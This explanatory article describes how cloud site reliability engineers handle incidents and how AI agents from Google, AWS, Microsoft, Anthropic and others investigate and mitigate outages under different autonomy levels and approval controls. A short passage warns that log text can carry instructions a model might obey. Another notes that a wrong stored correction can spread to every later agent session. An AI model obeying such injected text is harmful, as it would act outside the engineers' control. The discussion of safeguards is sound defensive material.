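# AI agents in cloud incident response and the skills of site reliability engineers

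## What does an engineer on call for a cloud service do, and what must they know?

A site reliability engineer (SRE) keeps a software service available and restores it when it fails. The job developed at companies that run very large internet services, such as search, email, video, and the computing capacity that other firms rent as "the cloud". Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the discipline at Google, describes it as what happens when "you ask a software engineer to design an operations function". SREs write software to automate repetitive operational work, so that a company does not have to hire operators as fast as its service grows. They also respond to alarms when something breaks. Since 2024, cloud companies have passed a growing share of those alarms to incident agents, which are language models that investigate a failure and propose or carry out a fix.

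Google has published the fullest accounts of on-call work. A completely rewritten edition of its *Site Reliability Engineering* covers the impact of AI, but the first edition and its companion workbook are the better baseline because they describe the job before AI agents. Both books offer practitioners' advice from one large company with a mature SRE organisation, but many developer teams go on call for their own services without any SREs.

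An on-call engineer receives alerts during a set shift and must respond to them. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The first limit is so short because a service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to reach a laptop during an outage, the service has already missed that target.

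An incident is an event that degrades or interrupts a service and needs a response. A large incident is called an outage. Google estimates that the average incident takes 6 hours of work, and therefore allows at most two per 12-hour shift. If the follow-up is done properly, most of that work comes after the alarm has stopped. A shift on a healthy service usually has no incidents. SREs at Google spend no more than a quarter of their time on call and at least half on engineering projects.

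### From alert to review

*Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems* (Chan and Cooper, 2020) examines what responders do in practice by reconstructing 20 incidents from written reviews, chat transcripts and interviews with the engineers who responded first. It presents one of these incidents as exemplary.

An SRE is in a meeting when her pager goes off because the front end of her service, the part that receives users' requests, is returning errors. More alerts follow almost at once. She starts with triage, which means judging how bad the problem is, whether it can wait and whom else to call. Charts show high error rates in a few locations, and she suspects that the problem will get much worse. She pulls in teammates, opens a channel to warn other teams, and has a colleague steer traffic away from the unhealthy locations. This stops the problem from spreading, although she does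 not yet know its cause.

She now has time to investigate, so she forms hypotheses and tests them against telemetry, the measurements a running system emits. Telemetry comes as metrics (numbers tracked over time, such as the share of requests that fail), logs (a program's running record of what it did) and traces (the path of a single request through the programs that handle it). She begins with metrics, as did every engineer Chan and Cooper interviewed. The shape of a graph narrows the search. A sudden step suggests something changed and stayed changed, and a gradual slope fits a new release that is reaching the servers a few at a time. She also compares the time the errors began with recent changes to her service and the services it depends on. She then uses logs and traces to confirm that a new line of code is crashing programs in the affected regions. She rolls the service back to its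 last stable version and checks that the locations recover when they come back online.

After a significant incident, the responders write a review called a postmortem. It sets out a timeline, how the engineers tracked down the problem, how they fixed it and what would prevent a repeat. They also do most of the root cause analysis at this stage, working out what caused the incident. Chan and Cooper found that responders go through the stages of incident response several times, and not always in sequence, as new information comes in.

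### Why the cause can wait

When the engineer moved traffic before she understood the fault, she was performing a mitigation, an action that stops the harm to users whether or not anyone knows the cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells SREs to resist the instinct to look for the root cause of a major outage, and compares them to novice pilots, who learn to fly the airplane in an emergency before they troubleshoot. New SREs, especially those from product development, often find this approach unsettling.

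Many mitigations depend on where the harm is and hardly at all on why it arose, so an engineer can use them before finding the cause. An O'Reilly article on generic mitigations lists draining (moving traffic elsewhere), quarantine (isolating one bad database row or stream of requests so that it stops hurting the others) and blocking a user whose requests do damage. Draining helps as much against a failed network link as against a bad release.

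Incident response is measured by two times, and a tool can shorten one without changing the other. Time to mitigate is the average time from the start of an incident until users stop being harmed, while time to resolve runs until the service is fully fixed. In the example case, mitigation took less than 20 minutes. Full resolution usually takes longer than any other step, according to Chan and Cooper, and may involve significant changes to the code.

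Acting early has its own risk, as another of Chan and Cooper's cases shows. While one engineer investigated a service whose availability had dropped from 99.9% to 91%, a second engineer, on call for a system the service depended on, noticed that this system was close to its quota and tried to add capacity. He misunderstood the configuration tool and instead removed a server in one location, which increased errors in the others. He thought the change was safe, so he did not watch it closely. Chan and Cooper reasonably conclude that better tooling would have caught the mistake. The case also qualifies the rule about acting first, because an engineer who mitigates a problem before knowing its cause should still know what the mitigation will affect.

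### General skill, written procedure, system knowledge

Google's troubleshooting chapter distinguishes an engineer's general understanding of how to troubleshoot from a solid knowledge of the system that has failed. Written instructions are a useful third category that falls between the two.

General technical skill carries over from one service to another. It includes forming a hypothesis that a quick test can rule out, splitting a long chain of components in half to see which half contains the fault, and checking what changed last. SREs rely on it heavily because they are often on call for several services. Chan and Cooper observed them looking for familiar failure patterns in the health metrics, while software engineers who worked on a single product went to the logs sooner. Google holds that an engineer can investigate an unfamiliar system with general skill alone, but more slowly and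 with worse results.

Runbooks, also called playbooks, are written steps for handling a known kind of alert or failure. According to Google's *On-Call*, SREs usually write a runbook entry whenever they create an alert, giving its severity, debugging suggestions and possible mitigations. Google credits these entries with reducing stress, repair time and human error. A runbook covers only failures that somebody foresaw, and Google's *incident management guide* adds that on-call engineers must know the runbook exists.

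System knowledge is an engineer's understanding of how the parts of a particular system depend on each other, change and fail. A training checklist in Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* shows how this differs from knowing a procedure. For Mixer, a server that combines search results, the trainee must know how to roll back a release, and also which of the servers behind Mixer are on the critical path "and why". A runbook can list the rollback steps, but understanding why a server is on the critical path allows an engineer to predict what users will see if the geolocation server slows down, even when no runbook covers the combination of faults.

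### Unwritten, uneven and out of date

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), generally known as the STELLA report, is the classic account of system knowledge in this field. It came from a workshop named after a snowstorm and held in New York in March 2017. The participants, about 20 in all, included engineers from IBM, the online marketplace Etsy and the stock exchange operator IEX, as well as researchers from Ohio State University under the psychologist David Woods. Three engineering teams each presented a failure they had caught before it grew into an outage.

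The report's premise is that nobody sees running software directly. Engineers see screens, type commands, and use a mental model of the system to infer what the software is doing. These models are incomplete, and no two engineers have the same one because each has worked on different things. The models also become outdated as colleagues change the system. The report opens with what it calls Woods' Theorem: the more complex a system becomes, the faster the accuracy of any one agent's model of it declines.

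One of the three cases began when a team wanted a single new test server. To get around an incompatibility, the team changed the recipe that Chef, a configuration tool, uses to build servers so that it would install the newest version of the Apache web server. The team believed that installing one server could not affect the rest. But a routine Chef update, which ran every ten minutes, picked up the new recipe and began upgrading several hundred machines, where the new Apache failed to start. The site kept running with difficulty on a handful of servers that had missed the upgrade because their update mechanism was broken. The engineers had to work without some of their monitoring tools, which also ran on Apache.

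In another case, a normally reliable system started very slowly, and even trivial commands typed on its main server took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual in the server or the network. They switched to a backup, which soon slowed down too. The cause was Logstash, a downstream log-processing program that had almost stopped accepting messages, so messages backed up into the main server. An auditing tool on that server sent every command the engineers typed to the same backed-up log, so their diagnostic commands also hung. Killing Logstash fixed the problem, but the engineers had not considered a downstream cause until late.

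No runbook could have contained these facts, because nobody knew them. SNAFUcatchers call such hidden interactions "dark debt", a weakness that no one can recognise until a failure exposes it. Other system knowledge stays unwritten because experts are much better at solving problems than at describing how they solve them. Google notes that senior SREs keep track of the changing system in their heads and hardly notice when the documentation falls behind. Newcomers notice, but may not know enough to correct it.

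SNAFUcatchers also found no "root cause" in any of the three cases. Each failure arose from several latent weaknesses that had been in the system for weeks or months until a minor event combined them. Google's troubleshooting chapter similarly notes that several factors may be causes only when taken together. People still use the term as a label, but large incidents often have several contributing causes.

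The engineers started with fragmentary, inaccurate models of the system and corrected them quickly, forming and dropping hypotheses as they went. This evidence is limited because the teams chose the cases themselves, all three ended well, and there was no comparison group of equally skilled engineers who did not know the system. The report shows how experts use their knowledge of a system when it surprises them, but it does not measure how much that knowledge contributed.

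Such knowledge probably goes out of date faster than it used to. Malesevic and Heiser, senior engineers at Google, write in *AI in SRE* that continuous deployment produces a constant stream of changes and that AI code generation has let developers deliver "orders of magnitude more code". They are describing their own company's situation and give no measurements.

### How engineers have learned their systems

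Most SRE teams at Google do not expect a new hire to be ready for on-call duty for the first three to nine months. The trainee works through a checklist like the one for Mixer. Some teams start trainees with read-only access to the live system and grant more as they complete each part. In one popular class, students trace a request from the browser inwards to work out how Google News serves its pages, without help from the people who run it. They then diagram a part of their own team's system and present it to a senior colleague, who often discovers that their own understanding is out of date.

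The trainee next shadows the engineer on call, receiving copies of their pages and following the incident without the pressure of having to fix it. Afterwards, the two go through the reasoning together. Some teams then reverse the roles, so that the trainee takes the pages while the experienced engineer diagnoses each problem independently and is ready to help.

Trainees also learn by writing. Google's Search SREs ask each new arrival to rewrite one or two of the most outdated sections of the checklist, which sends them to the experts named there. When an incident needs a postmortem, the on-call engineer should write it with the trainee who is shadowing them. Experienced engineers learn from reviews as well. A participant in the STELLA workshop said that reviews repeatedly produce the experience of "I didn't know that the system worked that way".

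The rest comes from exposure, though the sources differ on its role. In the abstract of her 2024 conference talk, *Triage with Mental Models*, software engineer Marianne Bellotti attributed experts' quick insights to mental models "built up over years of operational experience", but held that people can also learn to form such models deliberately. SNAFUcatchers cite research suggesting that experts may need regular contact with a system to be of immediate use when it fails. Google warns that engineers on a service that is too quiet discover gaps in their knowledge only when an incident occurs, and recommends a minimum amount of on-call duty and regular drills.

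In June 2026 the incident-management consultancy Great Circle took this argument furthest. It argued that engineers learn a system's dependencies and failure modes as a side effect of deploying, tuning and troubleshooting it by hand, and that they will miss this knowledge only after the work has gone. This is a consultant's opinion, without data, and Google's training chapter gives some reason to doubt the simple form of it. The chapter describes a new hire whose team hands him every incoming ticket and promises that one day it will all click. It rejects this method because people trained by repeatedly reacting to problems learn less than people who follow a structured path and reason from principles. The chapter adds that if a queue of tickets were enough to teach the job, it would not be an SRE's job. On that view, an engineer could lose much of the routine work and still know the system,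 provided that someone organised the learning. But the chapter also says that no exercise fully prepares an engineer for on-call duty, and that real outages teach more than hypothetical ones.

Google's agents now investigate incidents and sometimes mitigate them without human help. Malesevic and Heiser report that agents also write new playbooks from past incidents, update old ones and draft postmortems. Engineers used to learn their systems partly by doing this work. What happens to that knowledge when an agent takes over the routine incidents?

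## How does an AI agent investigate an incident and carry out a fix?

Long before language models helped engineers with incidents, operations teams applied machine learning to telemetry, mainly to detect anomalies and group alerts. This practice is called AIOps. One fault can set off alarms in every component that depends on the broken one, so grouping alerts helps the on-call engineer recognize that a burst of pages is a single incident.

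*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces three generations of these tools. The first turned metrics, logs and traces into anomaly scores or labels, and left an operator to connect the symptoms and choose a response. Later tools also used a map of which services call which, so they could follow an anomaly back along the calls and rank the likely sources. Even these were mostly fixed pipelines that ran the same steps for every incident.

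Agents are the third generation of tools, but they have not replaced the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues still prefer specialised detectors for scoring telemetry at high frequency, where language models bring mixed gains at a high cost. Malesevic and Heiser write that anomaly detectors at Google raise alerts where no fixed threshold would suit every customer. An alerting agent then groups those alerts and adds context before other agents handle them.

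### RCACopilot

Microsoft's RCACopilot was an early language-model system for finding the root causes of cloud incidents. In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested it on a Microsoft email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. The system had two stages, and only the second used a language model.

In the first stage, RCACopilot ran a handler, a decision tree that on-call engineers had written for that type of alert. Each step queried a data source, changed the scope of the search (from a large group of servers to a single machine, for example) or suggested a mitigation. In one incident, the alert showed only that connections to a front-door server were failing. The error logs contained an "unknown host" message, which could have led an engineer to check the system that looks up host names. But the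 handler also counted UDP sockets, the endpoints that programs use for one kind of network traffic. The machine had run out of ports, and one program held 14,923 of its 15,276 sockets.

In the second stage, a language model condensed this material to between 120 and 140 words, and RCACopilot searched the team's archive for similar incidents. It scored each one with a formula:

similarity = e^(−0.3 × time apart) ÷ (1 + distance)

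RCACopilot measured distance by converting each incident's diagnostic text into a list of numbers and calculating how far apart the lists for the new and past incidents were. The exponential term favours recent incidents. With time measured in days, a past incident loses about a quarter of its remaining score for each day of age. Chen and colleagues added this term because 93.8% of the service's recurring incidents came back within 20 days. GPT-4 then received the five best matches, each from a different category of cause. It had to pick the one most likely to share the new incident's cause, or choose "unseen incident", and explain its choice.

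This design suits incidents whose causes have occurred before. But of the 653 incidents in one year of the service's records, 163, or a quarter, belonged to a new category of cause. GPT-4 could invent a label for these, but it could not gather any data beyond what an engineer had decided in advance that the handler should fetch.

### The loop

An incident agent chooses its next query based on the result of the last one. Zhao and colleagues consider this, more than any skill with language, the defining property of an agent. In their formal description, the agent keeps a set of possible causes. At each step it considers the observations so far, a dependency map, its stored knowledge, its tools and its permissions. It then either runs a query, runs a test, takes an action, calls for a person or stops. New evidence can change which cause seems most likely, but it never expands what the agent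 may do without asking.

In one of their examples, a new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache that never empties. Memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to clear it, and payments slow down. The checkout service retries its slow calls, and the extra traffic increases the delays until an alarm goes off.

That alarm, or the ticket it opens, starts the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a DevOps Agent that begins investigating when a ticket arrives and works out which other alarms come from the same event. In this case it would need to connect the checkout alarms to the payment alarms.

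The agent then gathers context. *AI in SRE: How Google is Engineering the Future of Reliable Operations*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Alert, a system that has about two minutes to do this before the alert reaches a person. AI Alert queries monitoring, logs, recent changes and the dependency map in parallel, then attaches its findings to the alert with links to the source data. Smaller teams have built their own versions. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes server-management software, published an account by the two-person SRE team at STCLab. The team used to spend 15 to 20 minutes on every alert, checking the same metrics, logs and traces by hand. It built an AI pipeline for this first pass and concluded that the runbooks had mattered more than the model.

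The agent uses the context to form hypotheses, which for the payment incident might be a bad release, a surge in traffic or a failing database. It tests them by calling tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for telling a model what a tool does and how to call it. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving the agent narrow, predefined operations instead of a general command line, and placing a broker between the agent and those operations to check each call against policy. They also advise treating telemetry as untrusted input, because a log line can contain text that a language model mistakes for an instruction.

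To rule out an explanation, the agent has to run a query whose result would differ between the candidates. For example, checking whether memory began to climb when the release went out would distinguish a bad release from a traffic surge, whereas either could cause checkout errors. Symptoms can also mislead the agent about which service is at fault, because retries and queues can make checkout look less healthy than the payment service that is slowing it down. Zhao and colleagues want agents to keep a record of competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, so that an early plausible explanation does not determine every later query. If the evidence cannot separate the remaining candidates, the agent should report that and call a person.

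The next step is to choose a mitigation. Restarting a payment server would reduce the delays for a while, but undoing the release would remove the fault. AWS's agent writes a plan that lists the actions to take, how to confirm that they worked and how to reverse them. Undoing a release is becoming riskier, though. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when AI-written changes reach production in quick succession, undoing a release may also remove bug fixes and security patches that came after the faulty change. They favour switching off only the faulty code path, or having an AI system write a targeted patch.

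A wrong action can do new damage, beyond the time wasted on a wrong diagnosis. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the examples of a restart that corrupts work in progress and a rollback that cuts capacity just as demand rises. It argues that the bottleneck in automated repair is deciding whether a fix is safe enough to run, since models can already produce plausible fixes. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes GuardedAct, a framework that treats the agent's fix as untrusted code. GuardedAct runs the fix in a simulated copy of the system, predicts how much of the system it could harm, and blocks it unless confidence that it can be undone passes a threshold set by the operators.

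Code review is a more familiar safeguard. In an AWS walkthrough, the DevOps Agent's plan goes to a coding agent, which edits the code or configuration and submits the change. A developer reviews the change before the usual deployment pipeline applies it.

After the action, the agent checks whether the service has recovered. A command that runs without error does not prove that the service has recovered, and a silent alarm is weak evidence because a restart, for example, would stop the payment alarm only until the cache filled up again. Zhao and colleagues count the incident as over only when the service meets its targets and the downstream queues have returned to an acceptable state. Otherwise, the agent investigates again or hands the incident over to a person.

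Few systems in the research literature both investigate an incident and carry out a fix. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and two can change a running system. The audit covers published research and does not include Google's or AWS's agents. STRATUS, one of the two systems with write access, can undo its own steps, and its designers guarantee, under certain conditions, that a failed attempt will not leave the system worse off. One condition is that nobody else changes the system at the same time, but several engineers may be working on it during a real incident.

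### The 2:33 AM alarm

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is a detailed account of an agent at work, published by the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. These servers pass users' requests to language models from several companies. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from one of the models were stalling partway through.

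Monitoring opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session. The agent had to establish whether the alarm was real, what had broken and who was affected. A dip in availability might come from a capacity problem, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in different logs. The agent went through five stages, which Somarouthu labels Orient, Measure, Classify, Rule out and Publish. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted a diagnosis to the ticket, saying that responses were stalling silently, customers were affected, and the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling. It had ruled out the other explanations, and it recommended a next step. It linked each claim to the query that had produced it.

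The engineer on call read this and typed one sentence, which Somarouthu gives as either "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". The agent had narrowed the list of causes to two, but the engineer still had to decide what to do about them.

According to Somarouthu, a human investigation would not have started at that hour, which makes the comparison an easy one for the agent. An engineer held to Google's five-minute response time would have been working for more than eight of those minutes, but might not have got as far as the agent.

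A week earlier, an alarm had gone off for errors on another new model, which looked like a capacity problem affecting the whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% came from two of the isolated groups of servers that handle the traffic. This pointed to uneven quotas between the groups. The agent checked that hypothesis with read-only credentials and exposed a hidden bug in a system that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night, in the middle of an incident, across dozens of accounts. RCACopilot could have done it only if someone had already written a handler that compared errors with routing records.

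The agent is the ordinary command-line version of Kiro, configured with text files that the engineers write and review like code. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and its access to the team's AWS accounts is read-only. It increasingly drafts fixes too, but an engineer must review each one. The agent uses the strongest available model for the main investigation and cheaper models for side work. For ambiguous judgement calls, it asks models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. Agreement is less informative because several models can share one false assumption, which Zhao and colleagues list among the known ways such systems fail.

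Much of the design deals with a limit on how much text a model can work with at once. The team has written 107 "skills", each a playbook for one situation. The agent starts with only an index of them and opens a skill's full text when a ticket matches it. Somarouthu reports that putting everything into the starting instructions fails at about the tenth runbook. Even with the index, long investigations reach the text limit before they run into any other problem.

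### How corrections and closed tickets become stored knowledge

When an engineer corrects the Kiro agent, the system stores the correction once and inserts it into every later session. The agent also edits the document that misled it. The team has accumulated hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs. The system also condenses closed tickets into a searchable archive, which later sessions query first. After a new kind of incident, the agent drafts a playbook or an addition to an existing one, and an engineer reviews the draft. After one incident showed the need to check each group of servers, this process added a step about it to the playbook for rate-limiting problems that same night.

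Somarouthu admits that this process has also failed. The pipeline that captures lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Because the system gives every stored correction to every future session, a wrong entry reaches all later investigations. An engineer's wrong idea about the system spreads less, since it affects that engineer's own shifts and colleagues may argue with it.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a stored procedure that resolved one incident may be unsafe after the system's design changes, and that an agent may later retrieve an incorrect diagnosis and use it to support another one. They recommend storing each lesson with the versions it applies to, an owner, an expiry date and a confirmed outcome. None of the memory systems they reviewed reliably does this. They also found no study showing that stored experience makes a repeat incident cheaper to resolve, so Somarouthu's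 claim that the system improves every week rests on the team's own experience.

Other companies collect lessons in similar ways. AWS's agent reviews its past investigations and turns them into reusable skills. Google's AI Insights system continuously reviews known incidents, extracts lessons for the agents and tags each incident with risk categories, which agents consult before they act. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, a study of 232 incidents over 17 weeks, describes a bot that guides the operator through the mitigation, then suggests edits to the runbook where it found gaps. The operator still carries out the steps, and the runbook keeps the lessons where both people and the bot can read them.

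### Google separates reasoning from execution

The Kiro team limits the damage its agent can do mainly by letting it change very little. Google wants its agents to act on live systems, so it has built a separate component to control their actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends the same split for the whole field, with the agent proposing actions and the system around it deciding which are permitted and when.

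At Google, AI Operator does the reasoning. It is the first to respond to an alert, and it runs several investigations in parallel. It draws on any monitoring signals, playbooks, skills that describe how to mitigate a given problem, and examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents that are available for the service. It can start sub-agents for deeper analysis, and it uses as little text as possible at each step so that the model does not lose track during a long incident. Engineers can watch its reasoning in a shared interface and comment on any step or redirect it.

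AI Operator cannot run the commands for the mitigation it chooses, so it sends a request to Actus, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call the Actuation Agent or the Mitigation Safety Verification Agent. The word "agent" may mislead, because they describe the safety boundaries as deterministic, meaning fixed rules enforce them whatever the language model proposes.

Suppose AI Operator tries to drain traffic from a location. Actus gives it a list of approved tools, fills in the missing details of the request and produces an exact plan. Actus then performs a dry run, which predicts the plan's effect without changing anything. It also confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions under way. Draining a location may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous at a regional peak, so Google's controls verify that enough capacity remains. They also limit how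 many such actions can happen across Google's systems.

If everything passes, Actus can run the plan. AI Operator currently acts alone on minor incidents, while an engineer must approve critical operations. If the risk score is high or the live system looks abnormal, Actus stops the automatic execution and asks an engineer to approve. After running a plan, it keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the mitigation worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or revoke the agents' permission to act alone everywhere at once.

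Google applies the capacity checks and rate limits to people as well as agents. These controls would probably have helped the engineer in Chan and Cooper's study who removed a server when he meant to add capacity, since a dry run would have shown him the loss first. But they test only whether an action is safe to carry out, not whether the diagnosis behind it is right. If AI Operator identified the wrong location as the cause and the other locations had room for its traffic, the drain could pass every check. The drain wouldn't help users, though it would probably do little further harm.

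AI Operator is supposed to discover such a mistake by waiting for a set period after a mitigation. If the alert clears, its work is finished. If the incident continues, it investigates again and forms a new plan. When it cannot find the cause, or the situation falls outside its safe limits, it escalates to an engineer and posts its whole investigation history to Google's incident system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say this lets the engineer continue without starting from scratch. But the engineer also joins after the agent has run out of explanations, and first learns about the failing system from the agent's account.

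## Where are these agents in use, and what may they do without approval?

An agent's autonomy level defines which steps software does and which a person does. It determines whether an engineer sees routine incidents or only those the agent cannot solve. Google defines five levels.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Acts | Directs a fix of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
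| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Engineer | Software | Engineer |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Engineer |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

These column headings follow the prose of Google's white paper. In the paper's table, Malesevic and Heiser head the third column "Mitigate", but its entries make sense only if they show who approves a fix. The entry for L2 is "Human", for example, even though an L2 agent carries out fixes. The table also assigns monitoring to software at every level, whereas in the prose L0 is wholly manual and automated monitoring begins at L1. The table is closer to how the job has worked, since Google's engineers were responding to automatic alerts long before language models.

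At L3, an agent acts alone in specific, well-defined scenarios, and engineers handle anything new. An L4 agent would also work out a sequence of actions for incidents that no simple playbook covers, watch the results and change course. Malesevic and Heiser place AI Operator at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. L3 and L4 are less distinct than the table suggests, because AI Operator tries again after a failed mitigation, which already fits part of their definition of L4.

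Google expects engineers to stop approving routine fixes before long. Malesevic and Heiser describe L2 as either a fallback for when a safety check fails or a short-lived stage in which engineers learn to trust the safety nets. If that plan works, engineers will mostly be asked to approve risky fixes.

The levels rank agents by what they may do to the live system, which can hide how early the engineer's own work changes. At L1, an agent already takes over the investigation, although it may not change the system. If engineers learn a system largely by investigating it, a read-only agent could affect their knowledge as much as one that carries out fixes.

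Google uses several tools at L1. Incident Hypothesis gives the engineer on call a single lead on the cause, with steps for checking it. Investigation Dashboards run more than a hundred automatic symptom checks, written by various product teams, and show the relevant evidence on one screen. Detectr, a monitoring system, looks for signs of outages in social media posts, support requests and forum complaints. Teams in Google's Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search divisions have adopted it to catch problems that the metrics miss.

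### What moves an agent up a level

At Google, an agent reaches L1 more or less as soon as the tools exist and engineers use them. L2 requires more confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way to carry them out. L3 is harder to reach because nobody checks the action before it happens. To qualify, an agent needs a sustained, statistically significant success rate on past incidents whose correct handling human experts have verified.

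Google calls these verified records Gold data. It uses them to calibrate a larger set of software-generated labels, and it tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A proposed mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the record exactly, including the program and version to roll back, so a vague suggestion to "rollback" does not count.

Some of the Gold labels come from engineers on call. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the incident tool suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This takes little effort and happens while the engineer's memory is fresh. But the label records what somebody did, which may not have been the best action. Malesevic and Heiser do not say what success rate an agent must reach.

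Microsoft gives looser advice to customers of Azure, its cloud business. *Run modes*, part of the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, tells them to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, find the patterns they consistently approve, and let the agent act on those without approval. Consistent approval is weak evidence that the recommendations are sound, because engineers may approve them without checking.

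ResolveAI, a company that sells agents for SRE teams, asks for a trial on each alert rule. According to its press release of 19 November 2026, carried by Business News This Week, the agent works every page and records what it would have done, while the team's existing rotation continues unchanged. Engineers then grade those decisions. This is a better test than counting approvals because the engineers also reach their own answers. But the trial uses the alerts a team knows best, so a good record there is weak evidence of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar one.

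### Who carries out the fix

The companies that sell or use these agents describe them similarly but differ a good deal in what they let the agents do. AWS began general sales of its DevOps Agent on 31 March 2026, three weeks after Microsoft did the same with Azure SRE Agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, uses an agent for failures in the system that builds and tests its code. ResolveAI's product is called Primary On-call. None of these companies uses Google's scale, so the last column below matches their agents to it only roughly.

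| Agent | What it does without approval | What it leaves to a person | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | Investigates, links duplicate tickets, writes mitigation plans | Deciding on the plan and putting it into effect | L1 |
| Anthropic's build-and-test agent | Decides whether to page, investigates, drafts code changes | Reviewing, merging and deploying the change | L1 |
| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | Investigates, sends messages | Approving changes to Azure infrastructure | L2 |
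| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode | Also changes Azure infrastructure | Authorising anything beyond its permissions | L3 |
| ResolveAI Primary On-call | Takes the page, closes alerts, mitigates where policy permits | Alerts that need human judgement | L3, for chosen alert rules |

AWS's low position fits its customer stories better than its advertising. In its launch announcement, AWS calls the agent an "always-available operations teammate" that resolves incidents, but none of the customer stories there describes the agent carrying out a fix. At Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, the agent traced a fault to a misconfigured access permission, and the team passed the findings to the engineer responsible. According to AWS's FAQ, the agent likewise posts its findings and "suggested mitigation plans" to the ticket. Engineers can redirect it while it works, and the customer's access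 settings limit what it can reach.

Anthropic's agent works on continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each code change. Failures there mainly delay the company's own engineers, so it is a relatively low-risk place to try an agent. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra recalls a colleague telling him at 10 pm that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The agent found that the tests had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that enables a piece of code without a new release. It also judged that turning the flag off would be safe. Malhotra asked the colleague to do so, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. The agent's most common fix is a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys.

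Malhotra has a second agent that does act on live systems. Using Malhotra's own permissions, it releases new code behind feature flags, tries it on a small share of the traffic, and turns each flag up or down by itself. Google doesn't allow its agents to use an engineer's permissions. Malesevic and Heiser want each agent to have its own identity and to receive access only when a task needs it, because a single bad instruction to an agent with an engineer's standing access could bring down services worldwide. Separate identities also let investigators tell whether a person or an agent made a change. The kit that Anthropic publishes for other teams sets up a read-only agent, which avoids the problem.

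Azure SRE Agent has the widest range of actions. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, it can do anything in Azure that an engineer could do by typing a command, whereas Google's Actus gives its agents an approved list of tools. Permissions determine which resources Azure SRE Agent can reach, and the run mode determines whether it needs approval before acting. In Review mode, it might report that a program is slow because memory is running out, propose a restart, warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and wait for someone to approve or deny the restart. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the program and reports afterwards.

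Microsoft describes Review as the default mode, and a new agent starts in it. But customers also write response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a class of incidents, and each new plan starts in Autonomous mode. The agent's general setting applies only where a plan has no mode of its own. A customer who accepts both defaults therefore gets an agent that handles incidents without asking for approval, although Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production.

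Microsoft offers two permission levels, Reader and Privileged, when a customer creates the agent. An agent with only Reader permission must ask an administrator to authorise each change, even when an incident triggered the agent automatically. Microsoft says the agent does not keep the administrator's permissions afterwards.

In review mode, the agent asks for approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It sends emails, posts messages and queries outside systems without asking, unless the customer has added separate controls. Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve operations. In an example in Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a fix and a manager approves it. The approver may be someone other than the engineer on call, and may know the system less well.

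Many customers choose more cautious settings than the presets. In a guide in Microsoft's *azure sre agent* collection, an employee who helped a customer set up the product writes that customers typically start with a read-only agent, because they are comfortable letting it read logs and configuration but wary of letting it act on their servers. He advises starting with recurring, less serious and after-hours incidents.

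The changes Microsoft announced at its 2026 Ignite conference mostly extend what the agent can see and whom it can work with. It can join a team's chats under its own identity, collaborate with other teams' agents and, in a public preview, investigate systems that run on AWS or Google Cloud. Connections to Google Cloud start with read access. If a customer selects write access, the agent gets no more permissions than the customer has granted in Google Cloud. Microsoft also introduced short debugging sessions for individual applications, in which the agent asks the developer before reading any data and cannot change anything.

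Smaller vendors have also built agents that propose a fix and wait for approval before acting. Help Net Security's *Digitate adds AI agents for patch planning, service desks, and SAP operations* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses failed data transfers in SAP's business software, suggests ways to resolve them, and reprocesses the transfers after someone approves.

### The decision to page someone

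An agent can decide not to tell an engineer about an incident. This changes nothing on the live system, and Google's levels have no column for it. Anthropic's agent reads every relevant alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page the engineer or wait until morning. In Malhotra's example of such a rule, the agent pages if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment, and otherwise logs a note. Engineers write and review these rules, but nobody approves each decision not to page.

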